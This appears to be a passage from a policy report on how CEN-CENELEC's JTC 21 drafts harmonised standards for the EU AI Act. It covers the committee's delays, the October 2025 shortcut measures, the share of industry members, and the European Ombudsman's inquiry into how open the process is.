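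A single comment can easily get lost. In late 2025, before the enquiry had begun, the risk management drafters were already working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. A useful comment identifies the clause and the article of the Act that the clause fails to meet, and includes replacement wording. Persuading the national body to adopt the comment as its own also helps.

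The same skills count for more inside a working group. The AI Standards Lab looked for strong technical writers with experience in machine learning, high-risk software or safety engineering. Gealy worked in the space industry for fifteen years before moving to AI, and helped test and launch spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station, according to OECD's *James Gealy*. People with that background know how engineers decide whether something is safe enough to use, which is close to what Article 9 requires providers to do. Committee work also takes tact. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the real influence lies in how people say things, such as asking for clarification at the right moment. A researcher who hates meetings would do better to write text for a member to submit.

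## Delay, industry influence and secrecy

JTC 21 is about 19 months behind its first deadline. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. It replaced the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed, according to the European Parliament. The Commission cited the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

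### Why the standards are late

CEN-CENELEC and Commission officials explain the delay differently. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* reports that CEN-CENELEC told Euronews in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026 so that the standards would reflect the state of the art and have the agreement of European stakeholders. According to slides the Council of the EU received that September, the standards are also highly complex and the first of their kind. Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also held up work on quality management.

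These explanations are compatible, because a committee can have 200 experts and still lack people who can write testable requirements. The committee's size was also a burden. According to ETUC, JTC 21 issued advice in March 2025 on running meetings with very large numbers of experts, and a health and safety paper on coping with stress from heavy workloads.

The Commission also contributed to the delay. It ordered the standards about 14 months before the final text of the Act appeared. ETUC reported that the Commission reviewed the draft on cybersecurity in late 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the drafters started a comprehensive rewrite. That kind of delay is probably worthwhile, since the Commission would otherwise have refused to cite the standard later.

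For someone thinking of joining, the cause of the delay matters more than its length. A competent drafter speeds up the work if the committee is short of skill, but one more person with firm views may slow it down if members disagree about what the Act requires.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, hoping to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They had already paused new projects unconnected to the Commission's request.

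The first measure was a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts only "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. The second measure allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at enquiry. In that case, CEN and CENELEC say, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication.

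The second measure could matter a great deal to outsiders. For example, a safety researcher might notice at enquiry that a draft lets providers test a system only under normal conditions, and submit a good replacement clause. If the countries vote yes and the committee skips the formal vote, the weak clause goes into the published standard. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies can rely on that clause until the second edition is published.

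Within days, several leaders of the standards projects objected in a letter, which MLex summarised in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation. ETUC reported that some working group experts were also concerned, and that the chair of JTC 21 had drawn up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission backed the measures.

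Not everyone who objected wanted a more open process. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* criticises the small group as less accountable. But it also reports that many people wanted to pause the work until it was clear how the European standards would fit with ISO and IEC standards. A pause would have suited global companies that prefer international standards.

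Only experts who were already active could join the group writing the six late drafts, so newcomers are excluded at the stage when they could have the most influence. They can still comment in the working group and at enquiry, but with less time and a weaker guarantee that anyone will act on their comments before publication. An expert who wants to influence the first editions should therefore ask, before paying a membership fee, whether the committee will settle enquiry comments before or after publication.

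### New dates and unfinished drafts

The Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, before most of the standards could be ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start date depend on when standards and other support became available. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment that delays the requirements for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

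On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament said that all the requested standards except the one on quality management were still under development. The table combines the stages and plans ETUC reported in December 2025 with later news on quality and risk management.

| Subject | Document | Latest detailed stage or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | At enquiry from May 2026 |
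| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Framework standard | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Specification for AI systems | Rewrite under way in December 2025 |
| Datasets | Standard on quality and governance | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
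| Bias | Standard on concepts, measures and requirements | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| Technical support for logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | At enquiry until February 2026 |
| Accuracy of language processing | ISO/IEC 23282 | Committee draft in December 2025 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft in December 2025 |

The planned dates are not very reliable. The risk management drafters meant to finish their text in mid-December 2025, but it did not reach enquiry until May 2026. The Commission had also decided to assess every requested standard before it goes to enquiry, which adds a step but should prevent some rejections at the end.

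The postponement gives experts more time to improve the standards, though less than the full length of the delay. Companies need the text well before they have to comply with it, and the drafters will have made most of the important choices before a draft reaches enquiry. Someone who joins in early 2027 will probably spend a lot of time settling comments and working on second editions. The standards on datasets and bias may be exceptions, because they were the furthest behind at the end of 2025.

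The delay can also be overstated. The Commission's first deadline gave JTC 21 less than two years. EN 18286, JTC 21's first harmonised standard, took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request to citation. The October 2026 reform proposal aims for an average of four years, so if the two figures are comparable, EN 18286 took less time than the proposal's target.

If legislators also accept the plan to let other standards organisations contribute, safety experts might find a body that is cheaper or easier to join than a national one, but the new contributors could equally be industry consortia. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, sets different priorities in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, calling for more funding and simpler access for small firms, trade unions and civil society, and for clearer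 governance of technical committees. Those changes would help an unpaid expert more than a shorter timetable would.

### How much of the committee is industry

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, particularly on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved. In January 2025 it published a count of 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 academia and think tanks, and 13 civil society, which leaves 29 others. Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent, and civil society 9 per cent.

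More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

This method finds people who advertise their committee work. Consultants have a reason to do so, while a civil servant may never mention it. The method also relies on people describing their own role accurately.

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness started its own survey in March 2025. Citing the results, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

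Both counts could be right, and the difference most likely comes from how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with industry, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". Counting the 24 consultants as independent would leave company representatives at 38 per cent of the 143 people and everyone else at 62 per cent. The two counts also covered different people at different times. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, because the Commission's reply gives no response rate and the full results are on an internal platform.

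The survey's "more than half" figure also includes ministries and universities, so even if it is accurate, it does not mean that civil society is well represented. Neither count measures influence. Only a handful of members write much text, and a company employee who attends every meeting as part of the job can easily achieve more than several academics who attend when they have time.

Only the national bodies can vote. The Annex III organisations can submit a formal opinion on a draft, which the national bodies can see while they are voting, as CEN and CENELEC (2026) explained at an event for committee officers. They also receive some public money. The European Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standardisation work, not only AI.

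### One company in several delegations

The most serious allegation about industry is that large companies make one opinion look like several. A multinational with branches across the EU can join the national body in each country and place employees in several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and say much the same thing: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Dornier, formerly of BEUC, had also seen a company's expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from another. Other sources suggested that companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

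The tactic could work because the convenor of a working group judges whether there is consensus, and seven objections from seven countries look like broad European opposition. In meetings, members hear only a speaker's name and country. The committee's online platform also shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even a suspicious convenor may not know who employs each one.

Winning formal votes this way is harder, since the company would have to persuade each country's mirror committee. The evidence is also limited. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed just over ten people, some anonymously, and its examples do not show how often companies do this or which clauses they changed. The allegation is plausible and deserves a proper investigation, but it does not prove that the final standards are weak.

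The European Commission responds to the wider criticism by saying that industry has to take part. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and companies are the main users of those specifications. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude AI providers entirely.

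This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against Corporate Europe Observatory's more modest request to disclose publicly who employs the experts and which clients the consultants represent. A company engineer can contribute the same expertise when the employer is disclosed.

Companies do not all want the same thing, either. Hallensleben, then the chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. Smaller European firms may care more about clear and affordable rules, and they cannot send people to several delegations. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, with particular attention to how startups and smaller firms were dealing with the planned standards.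 A safety expert who wants a precise test instead of general good practice might find allies among the smaller firms.

Industry's influence makes an independent expert more valuable to the committee, but also more likely to lose arguments there. The expert is most likely to lose over strict clauses that would be expensive for companies and that the Act does not clearly require.

### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

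A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules were so broad that the source could not even discuss who was on the committee. The code of conduct is narrower, at least in the fuller wording that the European Commission quotes. It protects the identity and affiliation of other participants when an expert uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes. This is closer to a ban on attributing remarks than on naming members, but a cautious expert may still prefer to say nothing.

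In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the risk and quality management standards. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. By then, Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions.

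The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter containing 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. One question was about the European Commission's (2025) statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho thought this was difficult to reconcile with recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the results, but maintained that it could not interfere in the technical content.

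The judgments require less openness than the campaigners hoped. The duty in *James Elliott Construction* to supervise drafting does not extend to balancing the membership of committees or publishing their minutes. The European Commission interprets the duty of disclosure in *Public.Resource.Org* as covering a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone can now ask the Commission for the text of EN 18286, but not for the draft standard on risk management.

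The Commission also argued that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, read the second judgment differently. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on whether the public interest could also justify disclosing minutes or lists of participants. The question will probably stay open until somebody challenges a refusal in court.

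Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

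Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline makes the outcome sound better for the campaigners than it was. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the office has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The Commission does have some leverage over the two bodies, because its standardisation request already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved different stakeholders. The Commission could ask for more in a future request.

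CEN and CENELEC say they have been more open about AI than is usual for standards, and point to JTC 21's website, LinkedIn group and newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. But outsiders cannot tell from the newsletter who proposed a clause or who had a stronger one removed. Confidential meetings may have a benefit, though, if they make it easier for an employee to concede a point that the employer would rather contest.

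Experts who need to show a funder results can at least keep a record of their own proposals. CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy also lets contributors keep using their own material, as long as this does not interfere with the use of the joint text. A researcher who drafts a section on testing may therefore be able to publish a version of it elsewhere.
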